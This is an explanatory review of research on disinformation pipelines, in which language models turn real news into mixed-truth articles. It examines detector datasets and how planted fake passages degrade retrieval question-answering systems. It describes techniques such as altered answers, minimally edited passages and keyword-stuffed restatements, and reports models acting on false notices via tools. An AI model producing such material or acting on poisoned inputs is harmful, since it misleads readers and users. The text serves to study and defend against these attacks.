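# Disinformation pipelines that combine language models, real news and human editing

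## What these pipelines are and how they differ from plain prompting

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, or for political or economic gain. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it can write an entire news article by predicting one word after another. Plain prompting is the simplest way to get disinformation from such a model. A person asks for a false story in one request, supplies no source material and does not edit the result. In a pipeline, people and models start from source material, often a real news report, put something false into it and work the result into a finished article, much of which may be true. Several research teams hold that articles made this way are harder to filter out.

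The definition of disinformation above follows the European Commission's *online disinformation* page, which reserves the word "misinformation" for false content that people share without harmful intent. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* makes much the same distinction and avoids the phrase "fake news" as inadequate and politicised, though most computer scientists use it anyway. The distinction depends on intent, which is difficult to establish. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from a European observatory of fact-checkers and academics, warns that telling deliberate from accidental deception is often hard and may be impossible. It is no easier for a program that has only the article to go on. Some researchers therefore leave intent out, including Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey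 that also maps attacks on comment threads, evidence sources and retrieval systems.

*Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) describes three recurring kinds of source material in its overview of earlier work. The first is an invented event, which a person summarizes briefly for the model to expand. The second is real news, which gives the article detail and a professional tone; some teams combine it with an invented event. The third is question-and-answer data. Researchers take a question about a real news story, change the correct answer, and have the model write an article that supports the changed answer.

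People can step in at almost any point. They may supply the falsehood, choose among several drafts, add true facts or edit the final text. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, followed roughly these steps to build MANYFAKE, a collection of 6,798 false articles, but they used a model to choose the most convincing of three drafts and a fixed set of rules for the final clean-up. Two researchers checked a sample of the early output, but the collection otherwise mostly simulates human intervention. Because "human–AI collaboration" covers very different amounts of human work in this literature, it helps to check which steps people carried out in each study.

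### One library, three articles

Suppose, as an invented example, that a local paper prints this accurate report: "Ashcombe town library reopened on Saturday 9 May after seven months of roof repairs. About 200 people came, and the children's room has forty new seats."

With plain prompting, someone asks a model for a false story about, say, a library reopening, and the model makes up the town, the date, the crowd and the seats. Anyone who searches for the town finds nothing, which is enough to discredit the whole story.

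Changing 9 May to 16 May in the true report would produce a mixed-truth article, one in which false statements sit among accurate ones. So would keeping the date but attributing the library's closure to a lease dispute instead of roof repairs. A reader who checks either version will find that the library exists, closed for seven months and has reopened, and each confirmation makes the false statement somewhat more credible. The two changes are about equally small, but the second is much more misleading, because roof repairs are routine and a lease dispute suggests that somebody is to blame. The share of an article that is false is therefore a poor guide to how badly it misleads.

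People mixed false claims with accurate ones long before they had language models to help. For *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang, McKeown and colleagues (2022) read around 40 human-written articles that spread false claims. More than 55% of them mixed false information with correct information, and in those articles all but one or two of the claims were accurate. The sample was small and came from websites with poor factual records, but the practice is well known enough that the EU CAP Network's *Disinformation and media literacy* page, written for rural organisations, lists it among the standard techniques.

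### From word swaps to source material

According to Sun and colleagues, before large language models, programs typically made fake news by shuffling the words of real articles or replacing some at random. The results lacked coherence, and readers spotted them easily.

Careful changes by hand worked better. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, altered real articles that a detector called Fakebox had rated as sound. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered its score by 0.0073, on a scale that in effect runs from 0 to 1. Swapping who did what to whom did not change the score. They also mixed a story about Walmart with an unrelated one about local politics in Cleveland, as if the two were connected. The combined article scored 0.8585, higher than either original (0.7151 and 0.7652). These are single cases,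 with no success rate over a larger set, but they make it fairly clear that Fakebox scored articles on their prose style.

Later in 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from about 5,000 websites. An ordinary language model of the time treated a document as one run of text, but Grover modelled the parts of a news article together, as a joint probability p(domain, date, authors, headline, body). A user could therefore fix some parts, such as the website and the headline, and generate the rest. Paid raters judged propaganda that Grover had rewritten slightly more trustworthy than the human-written originals, 2.42 against 2.19 out of 3. They rated whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a question about style. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored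 lower than real news articles.

Grover could also detect machine-written news. After training on 5,000 of its own articles, it distinguished machine-written from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors and 50% for guessing. This was partly because of how the generator chose words. At each step it drew only from the most probable words, those that together made up a share p of the total probability, and discarded the unlikely tail. Human writers occasionally use words from the tail. The chance that a human article of n words contains none is about pⁿ, or roughly one in 700 million for p = 0.96 and 500 words. An article with no tail words is therefore very probably machine-written, and a second copy of Grover was well suited to detecting where the tail began.

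Zellers and colleagues admitted that their detectors relied on patterns of wording and did not check claims against evidence. They also named a threat they had not studied, an adversary who starts from a human-written article and modifies a few sentences. By August 2019, Schuster, Shah and colleagues were studying that threat in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They had Grover answer questions about CNN stories, and human annotators sorted the answers into true and false. A "malicious" user would add only the false answers to the story, and a "responsible" user only the true ones. This was already a full pipeline, with real news, question-and-answer data and a person selecting the output. In 2022, Huang and colleagues introduced a method that replaced one important sentence in a genuine article.

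Plain prompting became practical in 2023, once chat models could write a passable article on request. Sun and colleagues report that detectors easily identified these early stories, which lacked detail or consistency, and that researchers therefore turned to source material. The stories were easy to identify for detectors trained on similar ones, but not necessarily for others. In one experiment in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a detector trained on false articles written only by people and true articles written only by machines caught 4.41% of machine-written false articles, apparently because it had learned to treat machine writing as a sign of truth. When machine-written articles made up a third of the false training examples, it caught 98.04%.

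### Why researchers make false articles

Real disinformation is hard to collect. Huang and colleagues point out that websites often remove false articles soon after posting them. Untrustworthy sites also publish many true stories, so someone has to check every claim before an article can be used for training. The builder of a constructed article knows which sentence was changed and has far less to verify, though Huang and colleagues still had crowdworkers confirm that each new sentence was false. Detectors trained on these articles scored 3.62 to 7.69 points higher at recognising human-written disinformation on two test sets than detectors trained on other generated articles. The best detector still reached only about 65 on a measure where guessing scores 50.

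Sun and colleagues give a different reason, which is red-teaming: attacking one's own defences to find out where they break.

Publishing this research may help the people it is meant to stop, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. Others could spread the articles, and a table of what detectors miss can also show them what to write. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can build methods that hold up under attack without first exposing the weaknesses, and that exposing them publicly speeds up the repair.

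The Grover team had made a fuller case for releasing its model. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had withheld the strongest version of GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Rowan Zellers argued for the opposite course in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He wrote that the immediate danger was small because Grover needed extensive human labour to steer, and that a serious adversary could train a similar model for about $35,000. He also argued that the generator was the best detector, so withholding it would mean withholding the best defence too. The team gave the largest version to more than 30 research groups after vetting applicants. Zellers called this procedure far from ideal and asked the field to agree on common rules.

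The point about the detector was the strongest, but it does not apply to pipelines, because instructions for altering a news report can't be used to detect anything. Defenders need the articles a pipeline produces, and those can be released without the pipeline itself. Huang and colleagues released their data and detectors but withheld the generator. That looks like the better choice, even if it protects less than it did in 2022, now that anyone can use a far more capable chat model. The argument from limited danger was about the models of 2019 and no longer holds.

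### Where an article can be stopped

The first barrier is that the model may refuse to write the article. Wang and colleagues found that models frequently refused when the request was made in a single instruction. A model can also write the article but reveal that the story is false. In a sample of 480 MANYFAKE drafts, two researchers found 7 refusals, 7 articles that included a statement that they were fictional and 17 that corrected the falsehood they were supposed to contain.

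A platform can run an article through a machine-text detector, which judges whether a model wrote it, or through a truth detector, which labels it true or false, with or without outside evidence. Human fact-checkers also do the second job, but more slowly. The two kinds of detector are easy to confuse, but when Schuster and colleagues trained the same detector, Grover, for both tasks, it did much better at the first. It separated machine-written from human-written text with 94 or 95% accuracy in three tests, one of them on articles with a single machine-written sentence, and with 83% in a fourth. Its accuracy was 71% at separating true machine-written answers from false ones, and 53% on New York Times articles in which a program had deleted one "not" or "no" and inserted another elsewhere.

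Machine authorship is weak evidence that an article is false. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) tracked machine-written articles on both mainstream news sites and misinformation sites, and notes that heavy human editing can make such articles indistinguishable from human work.

Schuster and colleagues gave two volunteers the same task as their truth detector and allowed only the second to look things up. The first scored 0.68 and the second 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines how many articles a judge catches with how often the judge is right, where 1 is perfect. The difference is in the expected direction, but with one person in each condition it is only weak evidence that looking things up helps.

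### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a truth detector works. The miss rate is the share of false articles it labels true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true articles it labels false.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 articles, of which 100 are false. Its detector labels 20 of the false articles as true, a miss rate of 20%, and 90 of the 900 true articles as false, a false-alarm rate of 10%. It therefore flags 170 articles as false, but more than half of them are true. Its overall accuracy is 89%. A program that labelled every article as true would be 90% accurate but miss every false one, so accuracy alone is not very informative when false articles are rare.

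Fakebox's results on real data show the trade-off between missing false articles and flagging true ones. On a public set of 6,335 unaltered articles, Zhou and colleagues found that it missed 19.74% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 56.03% of the true ones. Both figures exclude the 978 articles on which Fakebox gave no verdict. Some studies can provide only one of these rates. MANYFAKE contains only false articles, so it can't measure false alarms, and a detector that labelled every article false would get a perfect score on it.

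## Datasets built from invented events and real news stories

A detector's miss rate depends partly on what the false articles were made from. In *Disinformation Detection*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2023) varied this material and kept the detector the same. They started with ISOT, a widely used corpus of 21,417 true reports, all from Reuters, and about 23,500 false articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. They used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to turn this corpus into three new collections of false articles. The detector was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often train further to classify text.

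| Collection | What went in | What ChatGPT did | Articles | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | False stories from websites | Nothing | 23,525 | 0.07% |
| Light rewrite | One false story | Polished the wording | 23,278 | 1.20% |
| Blend | One false story and one true report | Merged them | 1,000 | 15.40% |
| Invented event | One true report | Kept its people, places and dates and set them in a made-up event | 1,737 | 77.93% |

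The light rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, but swearing and informal language both fell by about 74%. The blends were less consistent. ChatGPT sometimes put the two stories one after the other and joined them with "meanwhile", so Jiang and colleagues devised the fourth collection, in which every invented event was connected with the 2028 US presidential election. ChatGPT wrote each of these stories three times, in the styles of CNN, Fox News and Reuters.

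None of the four collections came from plain prompting, so the figures compare pipelines only with one another and with human writing. They also describe systems from 2023 and are poor evidence about current ones. The problems in how the team built and counted its collections will stay relevant longer, because several also occur in other datasets.

### What the 77.93% counts

Jiang and colleagues report 445 misses in the invented-event collection. That would be 26% of 1,737 articles. A miss rate of 77.93% would require a total of 571 articles.

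The misses by outlet style suggest the same total. Of 571 articles in each style, the detector missed 300 for CNN (52.5%), 290 for Fox News (50.8%) and 379 for Reuters (66.4%). Since 1,737 is exactly three times 579, 571 is almost certainly the number of source reports, each with three versions. Eight reports seem to have dropped out, and the paper doesn't explain why.

In the headline figure, a report probably counts as missed if at least one of its three versions passed as true. The figure is not the share of articles that the detector missed, which was 56.6% (969 of 1,713) over all three styles. Nor can 445 be the number of reports whose three versions all passed, because only 290 of the Fox-style versions did.

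A rough check supports this. If the three versions of a report had passed or failed independently of one another, the share of reports with at least one miss would have been

1 − (1 − 0.525)(1 − 0.508)(1 − 0.664) ≈ 0.92.

If the misses had overlapped as much as possible, the share would have been 66.4%, the rate for the Reuters style alone. The reported 77.93% lies between the two, about as expected for three versions of the same story. Counting a report when two of its three versions passed could also produce 445. But then at most 79 reports could have had all three versions pass, fewer than the roughly 101 expected by chance, and versions of one story should overlap more than chance. Jiang and colleagues never state their rule, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

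The other collections have one article per source story or pair of stories, so 56.6% is the figure to compare with 15.40%. The higher number would matter to someone who posts all three versions and needs only one to get through, though posting all three also gives the platform three chances to notice.

### Mixed truth or unfamiliar text?

A rise from 15% to 57% is still large, but it is hard to establish from this corpus that true details hide false ones.

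The 0.07% baseline is doubtful because the detector had probably seen many of the test articles in training. Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that they trained it on the human-written corpus, and the 0.07% covers every false article in that corpus. Elsewhere, they describe the training data only as news from diverse outlets. They don't name their detector, but it may be the public RoBERTa model described on Hugging Face's *Fake News Recognition* page, which has a similar length limit and was trained on over 40,000 articles. A test on unseen articles would probably have given a very low figure too. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, the work they cite for their detector, trained RoBERTa on part of ISOT and reached 99.9% accuracy on the rest, using only headlines.

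Nobody can tell true news from false that reliably from headlines alone. The accuracy is probably so high because all the true reports in ISOT come from one news agency, Reuters, and all the false ones come from elsewhere. *FakeSwarm* (2023) noted that articles opening with the Reuters name were always true, and removed the name before training. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, checked the whole corpus and found the Reuters tag in 99.21% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones.

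When Verma removed the tag and 6,251 duplicate articles, the F1 score of a simple word-counting classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Also deleting the thousand most predictive words still left it at 0.926. The words that counted most towards "true" were newswire habits such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while those that counted towards "false" included "video" and "featured image". Verma then tested three detectors trained on ISOT on a separate set of fact-checked political statements, and they did little better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones. This is a harsh test because the statements average 18 words, but the result fits the audit's other evidence that such detectors mostly recognise a news agency's house style.

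This may explain the four miss rates. The light rewrites contain nothing from Reuters, the blends contain one Reuters report each, and the invented-event articles take all their people, places and dates from Reuters. A detector that had learned to recognise Reuters material would miss more articles at each step, whether or not the truth of the details affected its judgement. It would also miss the Reuters-style versions most often, as this one did. Jiang and colleagues attribute that result to political bias, arguing that the detector treats centrist news as true and partisan news as false, but the make-up of the corpus seems a simpler explanation.

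The invented event is itself unfamiliar. The articles in ISOT end in February 2018, and a detector that judges only text has no information about the current year. A reader in 2023 could presumably have rejected many of these articles because they described events around an election five years away, so the 57% figure does not show how many people the articles would have fooled.

The published results cannot show how much of the rise comes from mixing in truth, because all the true material in this corpus comes from Reuters and all the Reuters material is true. Machine wording on its own can explain only a limited part of the rise, since the light rewrites raised the miss rate by only about one percentage point. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the harder articles were too unlike the training data. Iceland found much the same with other material. When detectors of this type were moved from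 one dataset to another, most of their scores fell to around the level of guessing.

The paper lacks a very useful comparison, in which ChatGPT would rewrite the same Reuters reports in the same three styles without the invented event. If the detector had labelled about 57% of those accurate articles as true, the invention would have made no difference to its labels. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate for machine-written true news.

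Jiang and colleagues also tested a second detector. They had GPT-4 pick out the people, places, dates and events in each article, assess whether the events were factual and the details consistent, and give a score. It missed 4.7% of the light rewrites, 11.9% of the blends and 22.2% of the invented-event articles. The order of difficulty is the same as for the first detector, but the miss rate rises much less, so a good part of the 77.93% was a weakness of that detector. When GPT-4 skipped the events, it missed 71.2% of the invented-event articles. These figures don't come with false-alarm rates either, and a model prompted to look for misleading content may well flag honest articles too.

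### True news that a machine has rewritten

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) used FakeNewsNet, a collection of political stories checked by PolitiFact and celebrity stories checked by GossipCop. ChatGPT wrote full articles from the titles and short descriptions of false stories, producing 4,084 false articles about celebrities and 97 about politics. The central falsehood came from a person and the model supplied the detail, with no deliberate effort to keep any of the content true. For example, the model added a home spa to a story about a celebrity couple's panic room.

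The team also compared this method with plain prompting, using a score for how closely two bodies of text resemble each other. Plainly prompted articles scored 1.2% and 3.1% for resemblance to human-written false news on the two sets, while articles written from summaries scored about 72% on both. The team did not run its detectors on the plainly prompted articles, so these results don't show whether those articles were easier to filter.

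Ten detectors were then trained on human-written true news and on false news written by both humans and machines. On the celebrity set, they missed at most about 2% of the machine-written false articles but between 22% and 44% of the human-written ones.

Su and colleagues next had ChatGPT paraphrase true reports. The detectors labelled between 42% and 76% of these accurate articles false, depending on the detector. No true article in the training data had been machine-written, so the detectors had learned to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood. Adding paraphrased true news to the training data cut the false-alarm rate on such articles to between 5% and 11%. It also raised the detection rate for human-written false articles by 6 to 13 percentage points. The before-and-after comparison leaves out machine-written false articles, which the detectors would be worse at catching once they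 stopped relying on that sign.

Jiang's detector missed many machine-written articles, while Su's flagged nearly all of them. The detectors' training data explains this difference better than any general property of machine-written news.

The same gap affects a medical dataset from June 2023. For *Med-MMHL*, Sun, He and colleagues (2023) randomly selected about half of a set of true health articles. Each sentence in these articles had a 10% to 50% chance of being replaced by one expressing the opposite view, and ChatGPT then polished the whole text. This produced 2,095 mixed-truth articles. The accompanying collection of single sentences contains 17,608 false and 41,365 true sentences, so about 30% are false, which is the middle of the intended range.

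Reversing sentences at random is a crude way to mislead. Applied to the Ashcombe report, it might produce an article that contradicts itself, saying that the library stayed closed on Saturday and that 200 people came in to try the new seats. Reversing an opinion also doesn't necessarily produce a falsehood. One example in the paper changes agreement that COVID-19 was the worst crisis of a generation into disagreement, which is more a bad judgement than a false statement.

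The best detector reached 95.8% accuracy on Med-MMHL, with a miss rate of 7.7% and very few false alarms. That score pools the mixed-truth articles with human-written false news and short claims, so we can't tell from it how hard the mixed-truth articles were to detect. The dataset also has no true articles polished by ChatGPT, so a detector could do well on the altered articles just by noticing the polish.

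### MegaFake and the problem of labels

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) avoided that gap in *MegaFake*. They used two models, GLM and Llama, to rework FakeNewsNet into 129,085 articles labelled false and 41,706 labelled true. The true articles are either polished versions of accurate reports or summaries that combine two of them.

The false articles come in four kinds. To make one kind, the blends, a program grouped stories by topic and paired a true story with a false one on a similar subject, and a model merged each pair into a single article. Matching by topic should avoid the "meanwhile" problem that Jiang and colleagues ran into. The 9,697 blends make up only about 8% of the false articles. For another kind, models edited details such as events and numbers in true reports, and for a third they wrote new articles from a short message.

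In the largest group, the models changed only the tone of each story and were told to leave its content alone. They made false stories sound sober and true stories sound sensational, and MegaFake labels both kinds false. Based on the counts, 14,390 of the 22,730 stories that each model restyled appear to have been true. If so, about 22% of the stories MegaFake labels false are accurate but sensational in tone. The team labels them false because a sensational style can mislead readers about how far to trust a report. For a truth detector, though, these labels are wrong, and training on them teaches it to judge tone.

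The published test results also appear to have their headings the wrong way round. If x is the share of test articles that are true, a detector's accuracy must equal x times its success rate on true articles plus (1 − x) times its success rate on false ones. For DeBERTa, one of the stronger small detectors, the figures on the GLM articles are

0.9086 = 0.9415x + 0.8138(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.74. But 74% is the share of GLM's articles that are *false*. The Llama articles show the same reversal at 77%, and other detectors' figures agree.

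With the headings as they stand, DeBERTa missed 19% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the true ones. Exchanging the headings swaps these rates, to 6% missed and 19% wrongly flagged. This fits better with Su and colleagues' finding that detectors of this kind make their mistakes on accurate machine-written news.

MegaFake also shows that detectors perform poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on. A DeBERTa detector trained on MegaFake's celebrity articles scored 52% on the human-written originals, and one trained on the originals scored 49% on MegaFake, where random guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained in the ordinary way failed in both directions, which strengthens the case that unfamiliar text caused much of the rise in Jiang's figures. Annotators judged 96% of a sample of MegaFake fluent, but they were not asked whether they believed it.

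### Degrees of rewriting, and what they do to news rankings

On many platforms, a recommendation program determines who sees the false articles that detectors miss. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied this recommendation step in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, using about 56,000 machine-written articles, again based on GossipCop's celebrity news.

The dataset has three levels, based on how much the model contributed to each article. At level 1, the model paraphrased an existing story. At level 2, it rewrote the story to be more convincing, and at level 3, it wrote a new article from the title and main content. GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model reworked the false stories at all three levels, but the true ones only at level 1, because freer rewriting might have introduced errors. Annotators compared 400 of the results with their originals. In the sample,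 every article at levels 1 and 2 still described the same event, as did about nine in ten at level 3. The original falsehood therefore came from a person at every level.

Hu and colleagues trained two recommendation programs on the records of 5,000 Twitter users and had them rank lists of 20 articles, half true and half false. When the lists held only human-written news, true articles took 56.6% of the top five places in one program's rankings. They then added a machine-written version of every article to the lists. When Llama had rewritten the false stories at level 2, true articles' share of those places fell to 49.8%.

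They call this "truth decay" and measure it as the lead of true news over false, divided by the share of false news. On that scale, the figure fell from 30.55% to −0.80%, which sounds larger than a loss of seven percentage points. It was the largest drop of the twelve they measured at this stage. With GPT-4o-mini at level 3, the second program's figure fell only slightly, from 27.38% to 26.30%.

The level 2 comparison is somewhat unfair to the true news. Both programs gave machine-written articles slightly more than half of the top places, whether the articles were true or false, and only the false ones had been through the more persuasive kind of rewriting. But unequal rewriting can't fully explain the result, because the lead of true news also shrank by 14 to 18 points on the team's scale at level 1, where true and false stories had the same treatment.

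Hu and colleagues favour familiarity as the explanation. The recommendation programs process articles through an older language model, and text that is easy for such a model to predict may rank higher. Machine-written false news was easier to predict than machine-written true news, especially at level 3. But when machine-written articles first entered the lists, level 2 did the most damage in every combination of model and program. Level 3 became the worst only later in the simulation, once machine-written news had also entered the programs' training data. Familiarity may explain the later result, but not why the more convincing level 2 rewrites did the most damage at the start.

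## Articles built from altered answers, and their effect on question-answering systems

Question-answering systems look up documents and compose answers from them, so a false article can misinform people who never open it. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measures how much accuracy these systems lose when someone adds false documents to the collection they search.

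In the altered-answer method, a model writes a text to support a changed answer to a question. For example, the question might be when the Ashcombe library reopened, and the changed answer might be 16 May. Because the correct answer is on record, researchers can count how many questions a system stops answering correctly once the false text is in circulation.

### Four sets of inputs

GPT-3.5 produced both the false answers and the fake documents. It wrote one document per question in each of four conditions.

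| Condition | What GPT-3.5 received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Background document | The question | An attempt at a correct answer, including any mistakes it made |
| New article | The question and a false answer | A fresh text supporting the false answer |
| Edited passage | The question, a false answer and a real passage | The real passage with as few details changed as possible |
| Restatements | The question and a false answer | The false answer put in ten different ways |

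The model received no instruction to mislead for the background documents, and in the other conditions it received a specific falsehood to support, so none of these is plain prompting. The edited passages are mixed-truth articles. In one published excerpt, a report on a vaccine trial keeps the company's name and the weekday but changes the success rate from 98 percent to 50 percent. The restatements are meant only for machines, since a web page repeating ten times that the library reopened on 16 May would look odd to a human reader.

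### How much accuracy the systems lost

Each question-answering system combined a retriever and a reader. The retriever searches a large collection of documents, the corpus, for passages that seem relevant to the question, and the reader, a language model, produces a short answer from them. Pan and colleagues tested two retrievers. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and DPR compares numerical representations of meaning. Neither can check whether a passage is true. The readers were FiD, which is built to combine many passages and received 100 at a time, and GPT-3.5, which received ten.

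The score was exact match, the percentage of questions for which the system's answer exactly matches a reference answer. It falls whether the system gives the planted answer or another wrong one, so it measures lost accuracy, not how often the system gives the attacker's intended answer.

The team used 1,500 items from Natural Questions, a public test set answered from Wikipedia, and 1,534 questions about Covid-19 news from 2020. The fake passages made up at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus and about 0.1% of the news corpus. These are the exact-match scores for DPR with FiD:

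| Fake documents in the corpus | Natural Questions | Covid news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.73 | 23.60 |
| Background documents | 47.40 | 20.14 |
| New articles | 42.27 | 15.65 |
| Edited passages | 42.80 | 19.30 |
| Restatements | 30.53 | 11.73 |

On Covid news, the system correctly answered 362 of 1,534 questions (23.60%). New articles reduced that to 240, a 34% drop, and edited passages reduced it to 296, an 18% drop.

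Across all four combinations of retriever and reader, the three deliberate conditions reduced the number of correct answers by 14% to 87%. The largest drop came from restatements on Natural Questions, where BM25 with GPT-3.5 went from 423 correct answers to 53. BM25 looks for words that a passage shares with the question, so text that keeps restating the question tends to rank high. It placed at least one fake passage in its top ten for 96.80% of these questions.

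GPT-3.5's unintentional errors also did damage. The background documents it wrote reduced the number of correct answers by at most 6% on Natural Questions, but by 15% to 39% on Covid news, presumably because the model was more accurate about the contents of Wikipedia than about the news of 2020. The news corpus also contained less true evidence. DPR's top 100 passages included a correct answer for only 57.80% of the Covid questions, compared with 82.70% of those in Natural Questions.

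### Edited passages against new articles

Surrounding a falsehood with true text did not consistently make it more harmful to these systems. Edited passages, which kept more real text than new articles, did less damage on Covid news in all four systems. On Natural Questions, the two did nearly equal damage when FiD was the reader, differing by seven or eight questions out of 1,500. When GPT-3.5 was the reader, edited passages did more damage, leaving scores of 27.33 with DPR and 19.20 with BM25, compared with 30.07 and 22.60 for new articles.

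This was not because the retrievers overlooked the edited passages. For 71.45% of the Covid questions, DPR's top 100 included at least one passage from the edited set, compared with 39.50% for the new articles. Dividing the accuracy lost by these shares gives a rough measure of harm once a fake has been found:

- edited passages: 4.30 ÷ 0.7145 ≈ 6 correct answers lost per 100 questions reached
- new articles: 7.95 ÷ 0.3950 ≈ 20 correct answers lost per 100 questions reached

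A likely reason is that an edited passage competes with its original, which is probably still in the corpus, and that much of the passage is about other things. A new article is entirely about the false answer.

Length complicates the comparison, though. The corpus consisted of 100-word passages. On Covid news, a new article filled about 2.5 passages on average and an edited one about 1.8. On Natural Questions, a new article filled 1.1 and an edited one 1.5. In both sets the longer kind of fake tended to do more damage, so some of the difference may come from the amount of false text rather than the amount of true text around it.

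Pan and colleagues conclude that what persuades people differs from what misleads machines. Their evidence about people is thin. Three students tried to tell 50 of the new articles from 50 Wikipedia passages and were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they improved as they went along. This tested whether people recognise machine writing, not whether they believe it, and it left out the edited passages and the restatements. The conclusion is still probably right, and an article's effect on a question-answering system is a poor guide to its effect on people, because the most damaging texts in the experiment were ones that hardly anybody would mistake for journalism.

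### Three defences

The first defence was a machine-text detector, again based on RoBERTa, meant to remove machine-written passages before they reached the reader. When the team trained it on passages from the same experiment, it ranked a random machine-written passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one 99.7% of the time for new articles, 99.8% for restatements and 91.4% for edited passages. Training it instead on other machine-written text in the style of Wikipedia reduced these figures to 64.8%, 52.6% and 50.7%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The real text in the edited passages made them the hardest to detect in both tests, although they were not consistently the most harmful.

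Warning the reader model, GPT-3.5, that some passages might be misleading took far fewer resources. With the warning, its score on Natural Questions with DPR rose from 30.07 to 32.53 against new articles, fell from 27.33 to 25.47 against edited passages and stayed at 23.67 against restatements.

Voting did better. The team divided 50 retrieved passages into five groups, had the reader answer from each group separately and took the most common answer. This raised the three scores to 33.33, 30.67 and 29.00, compared with a clean score of 37.13. Voting therefore recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy, but it required running the reader five times for every question. Giving one reader more passages to dilute the false ones made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

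These gains are uncertain because the warning and voting scores appear to come from a sample of 300 questions, while the undefended scores come from all 1,500. The average of the warning scores is identical to one the paper reports elsewhere for a 300-question sample, and the voting scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 300. With 300 questions, chance can easily move a score by two or three points, which is enough to explain the warning's entire effect, though probably not the whole benefit of voting.

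### Newer models as readers

GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Studies from 2026 suggest that better models help less than one would hope, though they might be expected to detect when a passage contradicts what they learned in training. However, most of these studies tested models that are no longer the strongest available.

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave language models lightly edited real passages and had them write long answers. GPT-5-mini scored 82.69 out of 100 for factual accuracy with 20 clean passages, and 54.40 when half of them contained planted errors. It scored 70.33 with no passages at all, so the partly altered set was worse than no search results. The half here is a share of the passages the model received, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.1%, which is a share of the whole corpus.

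Their defence compares statements from different passages and discards those that conflict. If too much conflict or too few independent sources remain, it withholds the passages and the model answers from memory. This brought GPT-5-mini back to 80.52 with half the passages edited, and to 73.70 with all of them edited. The defence needs extra computation and searches, and it withheld the passages for about 13% of questions when all the passages were clean. It can also fail when several sources repeat the same falsehood, because it relies on agreement between sources.

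Warnings seem to work better than they did on GPT-3.5. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found that one relevant false passage lowered the accuracy of three open-weight models by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages rarely lowered it by more than six. When three copies of a model debated a question and then voted, a one-sentence warning recovered up to 18 points.

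*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks at fabricated evidence instead of altered articles. In its test, MisBelief, GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims and wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each. The model being tested then rated its belief in the claim from 1 to 5. Across the models, these ratings rose by an average of 93.0% after the evidence went through several rounds of criticism and revision.

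The percentage slightly exaggerates the change because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86 for obvious falsehoods, from 1.70 to 3.65 for claims that mixed accurate and false details, and from 1.94 to 3.91 for subtle distortions of the original article. It gave more credence to claims closer to real news, both with and without evidence.

MisBelief also lets us compare first drafts with a pipeline's output, which is rare in this literature. GPT-5's rating for the subtle distortions was 1.72 with unrevised evidence, lower than with no evidence at all, and 3.57 after one round of revision. But revision also turned many of the drafts from short social media comments into texts resembling news reports, so the comparison doesn't show that a single request for a news report would have failed.

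Two features of the test may make the models seem easier to mislead than they are. Wan and colleagues asked the models to judge each claim on the evidence supplied and gave them no way to look anything up, so a higher rating was a fairly reasonable response. They also report that fabricated evidence changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of 800 everyday questions, but they built those questions from cases in which the evidence had already misled it.

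Their defence has another model describe what the evidence seems intended to make people believe, and places this description before the evidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, GPT-5's rating of the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81. However, GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and the effect was smaller when other models wrote the descriptions. The published ratings cover only false claims. Honest evidence is also intended to make people believe something, so it is unclear whether the defence makes a model more discerning or just more suspicious.

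Any added text can disturb a model's answers, so tests of false passages need a comparison with genuine ones. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) retested GPT-4o on 74 questions it had answered correctly from memory. The model got 56.8% wrong when given three false passages and 37.8% wrong when the passages came straight from Wikipedia.

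A low belief rating also does not mean that a model will act cautiously. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments and changed schedules. They asked the models how credible each notice was, then asked them to use simulated tools to carry out the action it called for. Depending on the model, the models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Leaving out the credibility question raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

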